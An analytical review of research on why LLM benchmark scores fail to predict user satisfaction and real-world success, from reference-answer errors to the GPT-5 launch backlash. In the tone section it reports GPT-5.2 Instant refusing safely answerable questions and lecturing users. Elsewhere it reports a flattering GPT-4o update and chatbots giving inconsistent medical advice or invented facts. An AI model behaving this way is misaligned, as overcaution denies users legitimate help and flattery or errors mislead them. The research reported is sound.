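If system A is better than system B by the same amount on every kind of request, the mix of requests doesn't affect the gap between them. But suppose A succeeds on 90% of fact lookups and 60% of everything else, while B succeeds on 80% and 70%. A test with 60% lookups puts A ahead, 78% to 76%, but users who want lookups only 20% of the time would succeed more often with B, 72% to 66%.

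The mismatch extends beyond climate questions. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) drew on a survey of Danish workers and data on over four million requests to Anthropic's Claude to identify six common uses of chatbots: summarizing, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text and finding information. They then examined about twenty tests that leading developers report, and found a suitable one for only four of the six uses. They sorted the tasks and judged the tests themselves, so others might do so differently.

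In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter argues that such gaps in testing sustain themselves. Reiter works on AI that supports patients and has repeatedly seen LLMs write text that would upset them. No standard test measures whether a model can avoid this, so people treat the ability as unimportant, and then few see a reason to build a test. The argument rests on one researcher's experience, but it plausibly explains why tests tend to measure what is easy to mark.

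Liu and colleagues point out that real requests are hard to use as test questions because they are open-ended and depend on context, which makes it difficult to write reference answers for them in large numbers. Someone who asks how to cut the emissions from their home needs an answer that fits the building and their budget, and the test's makers know neither. They suggest drawing questions from the reports of the UN's climate panel instead, because the reports' topics closely match what people ask about. That would bring the test's topics closer to those of real requests, as MixEval does for general questions, but its questions could still be mostly fact lookups.

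### Long answers

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose the better of two long answers to questions from Reddit and explain each choice. People had written some of the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had written the rest.

The researchers analysed 50 of these explanations and 50 from crowdworkers in an earlier OpenAI project. In both groups, ease of understanding decided the choice most often. Experts mentioned factual accuracy more often than crowdworkers did (36 times against 20), and completeness decided their choice twice as often (12 against 6). Crowdworkers cared more about brevity and specific detail. The two groups had judged different questions, which may account for part of the difference.

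Three automated scores that compare an answer with a human-written reference matched the experts' choices only 57% to 62% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have matched them 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another about 80% of the time. The references were other Reddit answers, not curated ones, so better references might have raised the scores' agreement with the experts somewhat. One expert noted that both answers to a question about baldness had left out genetics. A nugget list could record that omission, but not whether a reader with no background in biology could follow the explanation.

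Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE-L work especially badly on open questions, because two good answers may have few words in common. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) had people rate 2,079 answers from seven models for correctness and informativeness. ROUGE-L's correlation with the ratings was 0.56 on factual questions based on Wikipedia, but −0.08 on open questions from Yahoo! Answers. BERTScore, which compares word meanings using embeddings, did no better, with correlations of 0.56 and −0.24.

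BERTScore's correlation of −0.24 is lower than its correlation for any single model (−0.10 to 0.26), so it can't be an average of those figures and probably comes from pooling all seven models' answers. In that case, the models that people rated more highly tended to write answers that were less like the references, and a team that ranked the models by BERTScore would have favoured the lower-rated ones. A GPT-4 judge reached a correlation of up to 0.85 on the same questions. Xian and colleagues also found that word-overlap scores penalize longer answers, whereas Arena voters tend to reward them.

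Even a good reference is of limited use if the grader can't apply it to a long text. For *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024) had 17 automated methods choose between two answers using references that experts had checked. Human annotators had picked the answer that covered the reference better, or called a tie, so the study tested grading rather than preference. On English questions, the best method made the same choice as the annotators 67% of the time, while a second group of people did so 73% of the time. The LLMs in the study rarely recognized ties, and the best of them identified 9% of the ties in English and 15% in Chinese.

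*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that works reasonably well but measures something that doesn't decide which report readers prefer. The study examined ScholarQA-CS2, a test for systems that write long research reports on computer science. One of the test's scores is the share of necessary points a report covers, from a list LLMs draw up beforehand. Experts read three reports on each question, rated how fully each covered what they had expected, and then ranked the reports by preference.

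| Experts' questions | Pairs of reports | Coverage score matches experts' coverage ratings | Coverage score matches experts' preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from the test to suit their field | 60 | 58% | 25% |
| Written by the experts themselves | 75 | 60% | 25% |

Since experts and scores could both call a tie, guessing would match the experts' preferences about a third of the time. The coverage score therefore didn't help predict their preferences, although it measured coverage fairly well. The 25% match rate may be unusually low, because the same score matched preferences on 47% of 600 pairs in a larger experiment with randomly assigned questions. In the smaller experiments, scores for citation quality did better than coverage, matching about half of the experts' preferences, so these experts apparently cared a good deal about whether they could trust the sources.

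*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a much larger collection of comparisons, also suggests that organization matters. Using a sample of 5,074 pairs of long answers, the researchers estimated how strongly each of nine qualities predicted which answer people preferred. Coherence and completeness had the largest weights, and factuality had a moderate one. About 70% of the pairs came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the researchers inferred preferences from upvotes. Automated tools scored the qualities, and a quality that a tool measures badly will seem to matter less than it does. Factuality is harder to measure than fluency, so its true weight could be higher than estimated.

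A well-organized answer can still be written at the wrong level for its reader. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) examined conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and found lower satisfaction when the answer was written for someone with less expertise than the user, particularly on complex tasks. GPT-4 estimated the expertise, and the satisfaction scores were also predictions, so the correlation doesn't establish that a mismatch makes users less satisfied.

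An experiment in *ExPerT* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Sixteen people rated three answers to each of their own earlier queries, which were mostly about chemistry or computer science. An LLM wrote one answer without knowing the person's expertise, one for the level the person reported, and one for the level that software predicted from their queries and typing. The two tailored answers averaged 4.01 and 3.98 out of 5, and both were rated significantly higher than the untailored one. An answer that suits a beginner could score poorly against a reference written for a chemist, because it leaves out details the chemist would need.

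### Errors in the reference

If the reference is just "London, England", a system can lose the mark for explaining that One Direction's members grew up in different towns. References also go out of date. SelfAware, a test from 2023, lists China as the world's most populous country, so a system that correctly answers "India" loses the mark. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, used an automated search to find current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five popular tests. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the references for these questions were out of date, depending on the test.

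The highest figure is suspect because it comes from BoolQ, where every answer is yes or no, and redrawing every answer at random would have changed only half of them. Without BoolQ, the highest figure is 37%. Human reviewers found that about one in ten of the retrieved answers did not accurately reflect the evidence, so search errors probably inflate all five figures.

Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model was marked wrong for giving the current answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, this happened to Llama 3.2 3B on 9.5% of the time-sensitive questions and to GPT-4o mini on 24.1%. If these figures are right, outdated references do the most harm to the models with the most current knowledge, but the true penalty for being up to date is probably smaller. Only 24.2% of those references were out of date, so GPT-4o mini would have had to know the new answer in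 almost every case. More likely, its answers matched the "current" ones partly because GPT-4o mini had also been used to extract those from the search results.

EnterpriseRAG-Bench, the test on simulated company documents, has a procedure for revising its references. Sun and colleagues had LLMs write many of its 500 questions, each from a single document in a collection of about 500,000, so another document might well answer the same question better. Before releasing the test, they ran three search systems on the questions, had LLM judges examine the results, and discarded questions whose references needed correcting.

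Further corrections come from the systems that take the test:

1. The program combines the documents behind the existing reference with those that the new system retrieved.
2. Three LLM judges independently label each document "required", "valid" (relevant but unnecessary) or "invalid".
3. A majority decides, with a bias towards the original documents. They stay unless most judges call them invalid, while a new document needs a strict majority to become required.
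4. If the set of required documents changes, the program writes a new reference answer and a new list of facts from them. It keeps the negative facts that catch known mistakes.

The program keeps the original reference if the labels from even one of the three judges fit the original set. If each judge independently notices a faulty reference 80% of the time, all three will notice it only 51% of the time (0.8³), so a given check would miss about half of the faults. The rule also makes false alarms rare. If each judge wrongly objects to a good reference 10% of the time, also independently, all three do so once in a thousand cases.

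Revising references during a competition would make earlier and later scores impossible to compare, so Sun and colleagues score every entry on the public leaderboard against the original references. They save corrections for later releases, after human review. A system that finds a better document may therefore get no credit for it on the current leaderboard, though the correction can improve how later systems are scored. The judges examine only what the systems retrieve, so they cannot add a better document that no system finds.

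### Users who want different things

Gârbacea and colleagues ranked models separately for each of 115 Arena voters. The average Spearman correlation between a voter's ranking and the overall ranking, across the models that person had voted on, was 0.43 using the Elo method and 0.04 using the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for most people.

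Both figures come from the same votes, so the methods must account for the difference. Elo starts every model at 1000 and adjusts its rating *R* after each vote:

$$R \leftarrow R+32\,(S-E)$$

*S* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *E* is the result that the current ratings predict. One vote can move a rating by at most 32 points, so a model with few votes stays close to 1000. Bradley–Terry has no such limit. If a model has won all its votes, a higher strength always fits the votes better, and in theory the best estimate is infinite.

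Suppose a voter chose model X both times it appeared and model Y seven times out of eight, always against opponents rated 1000. Elo would rank Y first, with roughly 1080 points to X's 1030, but Bradley–Terry would rank X first based on its two votes.

Records this thin must be common in the study. With 59 requests per voter, two models per vote and about twenty models in all, a typical model appeared about six times, and only two or three times for those with the minimum of 25 votes. Even someone with exactly average tastes would not reproduce the overall ranking from so few votes. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, that person's expected correlation with the overall ranking is only

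$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{15^2+20^2}}=0.6$$

An average of 0.43 leaves some room for real differences in taste when compared with 0.6, but much less than it seems to when compared with 1.

The lower figure, 0.04, is more likely a sign of unstable estimates than of unusual tastes. Gârbacea and colleagues favour it, suggesting that Elo smooths each person's ranking towards the overall one, which would hide how much people differ. But each person's Elo ratings started out equal and used only that person's votes, so they contained no information about the overall ranking. Elo could not have produced an average correlation of 0.43 across 115 people if their votes were unrelated to that ranking.

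The researchers' predictions from the topics and style of people's requests are also weaker evidence of differing tastes than they seem. For 18 people whose votes the researchers left out of the training data, the prediction errors were 35% smaller than those of the average ranking under Elo and 12% smaller under Bradley–Terry. But the researchers chose the model's design by its results on the same 18 people, which makes it look more accurate than it is. A more convincing test would split each person's votes in half and check whether the two resulting rankings are more like each other than like another person's.

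Other studies give firmer evidence that people differ. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study agreed on only 55% of pairs of reports. Some disagreements were mild, with one expert calling a tie and the other picking a winner. But the experts also ranked the reports by different standards. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

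In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied researchers asking about their own work. They built MyScholarQA, a research assistant that infers a user's profile from papers the user selects, suggests ways to tailor a report, and then writes it. They first tested it on simulated users, using 16 automated scores. It did well, and its reports covered 91% of the points a correct answer needed.

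They then watched 21 computer scientists use the assistant for 90 minutes each. The participants brought their own papers and questions, and were satisfied with 73% of its output. Their complaints about the rest included nine common kinds of error that the automated scores had not detected. Some profiles generalized from one paper to all of a person's work. Many suggestions would have narrowed the report too much, and the most common complaint about the reports was vagueness.

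Balepur and colleagues next checked whether LLM judges could predict these reactions. For each kind of error, they mixed every output that a user had disliked with two that the same user had liked, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. They gave four LLMs the same material the user saw, a description of the error, and six worked examples. None was significantly more accurate than a judge that always answered "liked".

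The task was deliberately hard, because one of the two liked outputs was always the one most similar in style to the disliked one. The study could also have missed a modest ability to predict, since its 1,044 ratings were divided among many kinds of error. The judges had no reference answers, but it is hard to see what reference would have helped. Whether a profile overstates someone's expertise depends on what that person knows, and whether a report is too vague depends on what they understood before reading it.

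### What better references could fix

Test makers can correct wrong, outdated and incomplete references if they keep funding the work. They can also add missing nuggets and weight each kind of request by its share of real use. In the earlier example, giving fact lookups a weight of 20% instead of 60% would put system B first, as users do. But weighting can't help with requests the test leaves out, and many requests for advice or writing have no single right answer to serve as a reference.

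Clarity and organization can't be measured with a reference answer, but a test could include criteria such as "explains every technical term", which an LLM judge could check. The test's makers would then have to decide how many missing facts a clear explanation can make up for, and the experts who ranked research reports did not agree on such trade-offs.

Separate references for beginners and experts could account for some differences between readers. In the *ExPerT* experiment, people rated answers written for their predicted level of expertise about as highly as answers written for the level they had reported, so a developer might be able to choose the right reference without asking the user. Personal taste is harder to accommodate. MyScholarQA highlights the parts of a report that it has tailored to the user. Some of Balepur and colleagues' participants wanted it to highlight whole sections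 and others wanted only the key numbers, so a single reference report could not have suited both.

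## Where have high-scoring systems disappointed their users?

A high-scoring system may disappoint its users because the score mismeasured the correctness of its answers, or because users cared about something other than correctness. Developers may also have tested the system in one setting while people used it in another.

People may also do no better with a high-scoring system's help, or they may dislike the system or want a different one. Experiments with exam questions and medical decisions have measured whether the help improves people's results. The evidence on preference comes from ratings of coding agents and from the reception of two OpenAI releases.

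### Exam questions in conversation

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested what happens when people use a chatbot to answer benchmark questions, rather than the model receiving the questions directly. Paid online workers answered multiple-choice questions drawn from 396 MMLU items on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with an unnamed chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. About half of the workers had to try each of the nine alone before opening the chat. All workers earned ten cents per correct answer and could ask the chatbot whatever they liked. The researchers collected 7,336 conversations, including those from two pilots.

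They also put every question directly to both models, in two formats. In the usual MMLU format, the model must reply with only a letter. In the other, it writes freely and a second LLM extracts its answer. On elementary mathematics, GPT-4o scored 74% with letters and 99% with free text, while people using it scored about 92%. Across both models and all five subjects, the letter-only score differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 percentage points, and the free-text score differed by 10. So a good part of the error came from restricting the model to a single letter, which no chatbot user does.

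The rest appeared only when people took part. The table uses the free-text scores and the results from workers who went straight to the chatbot. People's accuracy without help differed slightly between the groups assigned to different models.

| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78–81% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
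| High school mathematics | 41–45% | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College mathematics | 28–40% | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 46–55% | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 73–79% | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

Working alone, GPT-4o was about 25 points more accurate than Llama, but people using GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate than people using Llama. Among workers who had first tried the question themselves, the gap was 5 points. The benchmark ranked the two models correctly, which is all that system-level agreement requires, but a buyer who used it to decide how much extra to pay for GPT-4o would have expected far too large a benefit.

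The score predicted users' accuracy less well on single questions. The correlation between the model's accuracy when working alone and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. If the two accuracies had differed only by sampling noise, the correlation would have been at least 0.88.

Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which a worker got a question wrong even though the model had answered it correctly in all 50 direct attempts. They found more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o and used another copy of GPT-4o to label them. In 36% of them, the chatbot gave the right answer but the worker did not use it. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. In 69% of the conversations, the worker's first real request was not even a close rewording of the question. Often it was a related question that left out a fact needed for the solution.

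Workers also sometimes used a model's help to correctly answer questions that it almost always failed alone. In nearly half of those cases, the chatbot had supplied the right answer in response to a differently worded request. Workers could spot faulty reasoning too, which Llama produced more often. That explains why they were less accurate than GPT-4o alone but not, on the whole, less accurate than Llama alone.

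The chatbots did help. Workers who answered both before and after the chat corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The chatbots fell short only of what their benchmark scores suggested, and the experiment may exaggerate that gap because the researchers disabled copying and pasting. A student with the question on a screen could paste it in and score about as well as the model does alone. The results apply better to someone who has a problem in mind and has to put it into words.

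### Medical decisions

In one medical study, the loss was large enough to erase the benefit of using a model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searched the web), or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group, which served as the control, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

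Participants read everyday scenarios based on ten medical conditions, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They chose a course of action on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers could therefore mark models and people against the same reference answers.

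| Model | Names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentions one while talking to a participant | Picks the right action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming a relevant condition, which the control group had 1.76 times the odds of doing.

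Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

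The larger loss came after the model had mentioned a right condition. If *m* is the chance that a relevant condition comes up in the conversation, *a* the chance that the user then reports it, and *s* the chance that the user names one anyway when it has not come up, then

$$\text{user's success}=m\,a+(1-m)\,s$$

With *m* at about 69% and success below 34.5%, *a* can be at most one half. Even if a model had mentioned a relevant condition every time, its users would have succeeded only about 50% of the time unless it also communicated better. Participants hardly managed to separate good suggestions from bad. The models typically suggested two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of their suggestions were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions participants finally listed.

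The comparison on identifying conditions favors the models. An answer counted as right if any condition in it appeared on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave more chances to be right. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model free to name several would score higher with the same knowledge. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, because everyone had to pick one. The gap there was much smaller, around 12 points between the models' average of 56.3% and the best their users could have done, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

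The researchers also scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a test built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but their scores for a condition were largely uncorrelated with how well participants handled the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants' success rate was below 20%. The MedQA scores may still have measured the models' knowledge accurately. But an exam question supplies the relevant symptoms and leaves out most of the others, whereas a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention.

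Simulated users may help developers reproduce the missing step, but only after the developers have observed real users. Bean and colleagues had an LLM play the patient, and it named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The scenarios that were hard for the simulated patient bore no relation to those that were hard for people. Chang and colleagues had more success after training a simulator on real ChatBench conversations. On new questions, the simulator's accuracy with GPT-4o correlated with real workers' accuracy at 0.63, compared with 0.41 before training and 0.49 for GPT-4o's score alone.

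Both experiments used models from 2024, and Bean and colleagues leave open whether later gains on medical tests have helped users. Their participants were also acting out a scenario, without the fear or pain that might make a real patient more or less careful. Neither experiment compared how much people liked different answers. One participant in the medical study reported trusting the chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident", so some participants who chose badly may have been satisfied.

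### Coding agents

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) measured user satisfaction directly in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, first released in October 2025. They used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that does programming tasks by editing files and running commands. Each time the agent stopped work, the chat window showed a prompt to rate it from one to five stars. The software assigned each new conversation to a model at random, so a difference in ratings can't come from different people choosing different models.

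GPT-5 led Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users rated the agent 7.83% lower when it ran on GPT-5, a statistically significant difference. The researchers matched each benchmark to users doing similar work. In the table, a positive number means GPT-5 was ahead.

| Kind of task | GPT-5's lead on the benchmark | GPT-5's lead in users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing automated build and test failures | 28.9% | 24.1% |
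| Writing tests | 21.8% | 4.0% |
| Writing code from scratch | 19.0% | −17.9% |
| Fixing underspecified issues | 15.8% | −6.1% |
| Deep research | 14.6% | −7.8% |
| Fixing issues in existing code | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Administrative tasks | −0.8% | −4.6% |

Users preferred the model with the higher benchmark score on four of the seven kinds of task. Chen and colleagues report a negative correlation between benchmark results and user preferences, given as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the numbers they print have a correlation of about +0.30. With only seven kinds of task, the 95% interval around that figure runs from −0.58 to 0.86, so the data can't show whether GPT-5 pleased users more on the tasks where its benchmark lead was larger.

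Some of the single rows are also weak evidence, because they rest on as few as 35 ratings. Judging by the spread of ratings in the study, a comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points. Only two rows show differences clearly larger than that: build failures, where user ratings matched the benchmark, and writing code from scratch, where they contradicted it. Writing code from scratch was also one of the two most common tasks, which helps explain why GPT-5 lost overall.

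The most likely cause is the change of setting. The benchmarks give an agent a well-specified task and let it finish alone, while OpenHands users sent a median of ten messages per session. Someone starting a new program often works out what they want along the way, and a benchmark with a fixed specification can't measure how well an agent handles that. In rated sessions with GPT-5, users sent 32% fewer messages and saved 16% fewer changes to their shared code. The researchers infer that people were giving up. The drop in saved changes makes this more likely, since fewer messages alone could equally mean that GPT-5 finished sooner.

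Benchmarks matched users' ratings more closely in the study's other comparison. Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 above its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on all seven kinds of task, and it scored higher on four of the benchmarks, the same on one and lower on two. Two generations of models from one company may differ mainly in ability, as with the Llama 2 models discussed earlier.

### The release of GPT-5

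GPT-5 disappointed users more publicly when it reached ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported 94.6% on that year's AIME, a mathematics competition, and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With web search on, the model's answers to requests representative of ChatGPT's traffic were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. The company wrote that the model's gains "show up in everyday use".

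On the same day, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and four other models in ChatGPT. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that users got no transition period and that old conversations reopened in the new model. Users filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit with complaints. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, by a journalist who discloses having a partner at Anthropic, distinguishes people whose work routines had been disrupted from people who felt they had lost a companion.

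By the next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. On August 12 it returned for all paying users, and OpenAI promised plenty of notice before any future removal. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reports that Altman admitted the company had botched parts of the rollout, and describes users who found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o.

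The benchmark scores were probably accurate, but not every user received the performance they measured. GPT-5 is a group of models with a router that decides which one answers each request. OpenAI's system card lists a fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and a slower "thinking" model as the successor to o3, its earlier reasoning model. The announcement's scores came from high reasoning settings, which OpenAI called the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. The router also broke down for part of the launch day. In a post that Willison reproduces, Altman conceded that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, attributed the backlash mainly to the router.

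A faulty router can't be the whole explanation, since people wanted GPT-4o in particular and still wanted it after the repair. OpenAI (2026) wrote that some paying users had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming off GPT-4o, and had preferred its warmth and conversational style. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) sorted 150 user posts in English and Japanese, and counted 87 that expressed emotional attachment and only six that compared how well the models performed.

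OpenAI had changed some of this on purpose. After withdrawing an overly flattering update to GPT-4o that spring, it trained GPT-5 to flatter less, and sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% on a test designed to provoke them. OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that such a change can lower user satisfaction, so it knew that some users might dislike a change that improved its test results.

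Scores for answers, however good the references, could not have predicted part of the anger, because it was about how OpenAI withdrew the model rather than the model's answers. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work, with some overlap. Others objected to losing the right to choose. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that, of some 57,000 posts its researchers could classify, 15% were about trust in OpenAI and its response, about the same share as were about people's experiences with GPT-4o.

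Familiarity probably mattered as well. In the survey of chat assistants described earlier, people who had started with ChatGPT gave it much higher ratings than people who had switched to it from a rival. GPT-4o's defenders had learned how it responded and written their requests accordingly, so GPT-5 would have been at a disadvantage with these users even if newcomers liked both models equally.

### Complaints about tone in 2026

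On March 3, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant, then ChatGPT's most-used model, with a version meant to fix its manner. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reports feedback that the old model refused questions it could have answered safely, sounded preachy, and made unwarranted assumptions about users' feelings. OpenAI said these problems "don't always show up in benchmarks". SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported growing complaints that ChatGPT sounded stiff and overbearing.

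One of OpenAI's examples shows how a reference-answer check could miss the fault. A user asked for help calculating trajectories for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant first explained what it would not do, then gave the standard formula for a projectile's range. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help, asked for details such as the arrow's weight, and gave the same formula. A grader looking for the formula would pass both answers, but a user who only wanted to know how far an arrow flies might well resent the first.

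The older model also made an ordinary error when asked about the biggest signing of baseball's 2025–26 off-season. It named Juan Soto, who had signed a year earlier, while the newer model named Kyle Tucker. A conventional test with an up-to-date reference answer would have caught this error, so such tests could have detected some of what frustrated users.

OpenAI's account is useful evidence, because a company has little reason to invent faults in a model it had offered as its default for months. But OpenAI had a product to promote, chose the examples, and did not say how many people had complained. It is harder to tell whether the new tone pleased users, because GPT-5.3 Instant also made 26.8% fewer factual errors on OpenAI's test of medical, legal and financial questions with web access. Any rise in satisfaction could have come from either change.

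### Vocal users and typical ones

The people who complain about a release are not a random sample of its users. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. If a share *s* of users misses the old model and each of them is *k* times as likely to post as anyone else, their share of the posts is

$$\frac{sk}{sk+(1-s)}$$

If 2% of users miss it and are 50 times as likely to post as the rest, they write about half of the posts, so a forum can look evenly divided when nearly everyone is content or indifferent.

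Usage figures have the opposite weakness and can understate a model's popularity. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would permanently retire GPT-4o, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Out of 700 million users, that would be 700,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the figure alongside renewed protests by the model's admirers. But GPT-4o had returned only for paying users, who had to select it from a menu, while everyone else received the default. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, free and paying, it understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. Many of them may also have stayed with the default out of habit.

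Posts and usage cannot show which model a typical user would have preferred in August 2025. That would require a blind comparison in which randomly chosen users judged the models' answers to the same requests. Some of them would need to be people who had never used GPT-4o, to separate a preference for its answers from a dislike of change.

Star ratings also come from a minority. In the coding study, users rated only about 5% of interactions, and those who did tended to send more messages. Rated and unrated sessions differed little on the other 14 features the researchers checked, including signs of failure and the user's mood, so users who left no rating probably had much the same problems. With random assignment, if enthusiasts are more likely to leave ratings but equally so under both models, both averages will be too high, but the difference between them will still be accurate for the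 people who rate. The difference would be misleading if one model drove dissatisfied users away before they left a rating. GPT-5's shorter sessions make that possible, in which case its true deficit would be larger than 7.83%.

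## When users prefer a wrong answer, which measure is at fault?

When a user picks "Manchester, England" over the correct "London, England", their vote conflicts with the reference-answer check, and which to trust depends on why they chose it. They may have missed the error, in which case the vote doesn't reflect what they wanted. They may have noticed it but cared more about something else, such as a friendly tone, in which case the vote is accurate and the check is a poor guide to preference. Or the truthful answer may have been unhelpful, as "I don't know" usually is. Most studies record only the choice, so the reason has to be inferred from what people knew when they made it.

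### Errors that users miss

On Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues found that answers with more citations won more votes. For about 800 conversations, they had an LLM compare each cited page with the claim it was meant to support. Answers with more supporting citations won more votes (a coefficient of 0.29), but so did answers with more irrelevant ones (0.27). A one-unit lead in either kind, on the researchers' normalized scale, raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

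This doesn't quite show that people prefer falsehoods, because a claim can be true even if the page it cites is irrelevant. Answers with more cited claims also say more, and voters may have liked the extra content. The researchers describe the analysis as purely correlational.

An experiment gives firmer evidence that people can rely on the presence of links instead of checking an answer. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults AI-written search results on questions such as how often adults need vaccines, and added reference links for a random group. The links raised people's trust in the text and their willingness to share it, and it made no difference whether the links were valid or invented. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) partly conflicts with this result, since its participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers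 with valid ones. This may be because a link to an unrelated page is easier to spot than a plausible link that leads nowhere.

The best-known study of people choosing wrong answers, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh et al., 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. It tested the free 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. Twelve programmers, nearly all of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in about 35% of 56 comparisons, and 77% of those preferred answers were wrong.

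The 77% is less alarming than it sounds because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight test questions wrongly. If participants had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they chose would have been wrong, and about twenty choices are too few to distinguish 63% from 77%. A more informative result is that participants failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time, although they could run the code and consult documentation. Ten of the twelve named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, and seven said that ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had convinced them. Participants wanted correct answers but misjudged which ones were correct.

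Newer chatbots make fewer mistakes, but people still miss some of them. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The researchers made its first answer wrong on half of the questions. They chose questions on which online sources conflict, such as which non-primate animals first recognized themselves in a mirror (bottlenose dolphins, not Asian elephants). A small reward for accuracy gave participants a reason to want the right answer.

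Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Eighty-two of them opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none, so whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the question. People who opened more ordinary pages were no more accurate.

Some participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same facts as the neutral version but added emoji and opened with "Amazing question!". When the chatbot was wrong, these participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with it as those who used the neutral version. The researchers tested many results, and this one was only moderately significant (*p* = 0.03), so it needs repeating. If it holds, a friendly tone can win votes for a wrong answer both by pleasing users and by making them less likely to doubt it.

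Ordinary conversations contain such errors too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 user conversations. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error, usually a plausible one, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. Two users picked the option with the most mistakes.

### Choosing a known falsehood

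In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people stated their priorities and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Participants gave factuality an average importance of 88.7 out of 100, just behind helpfulness at 89.6. Yet their ratings of the responses were tied at least as closely to length, formatting and the language of refusal, which the survey had not asked about, as to textual signs of the qualities they had said they wanted.

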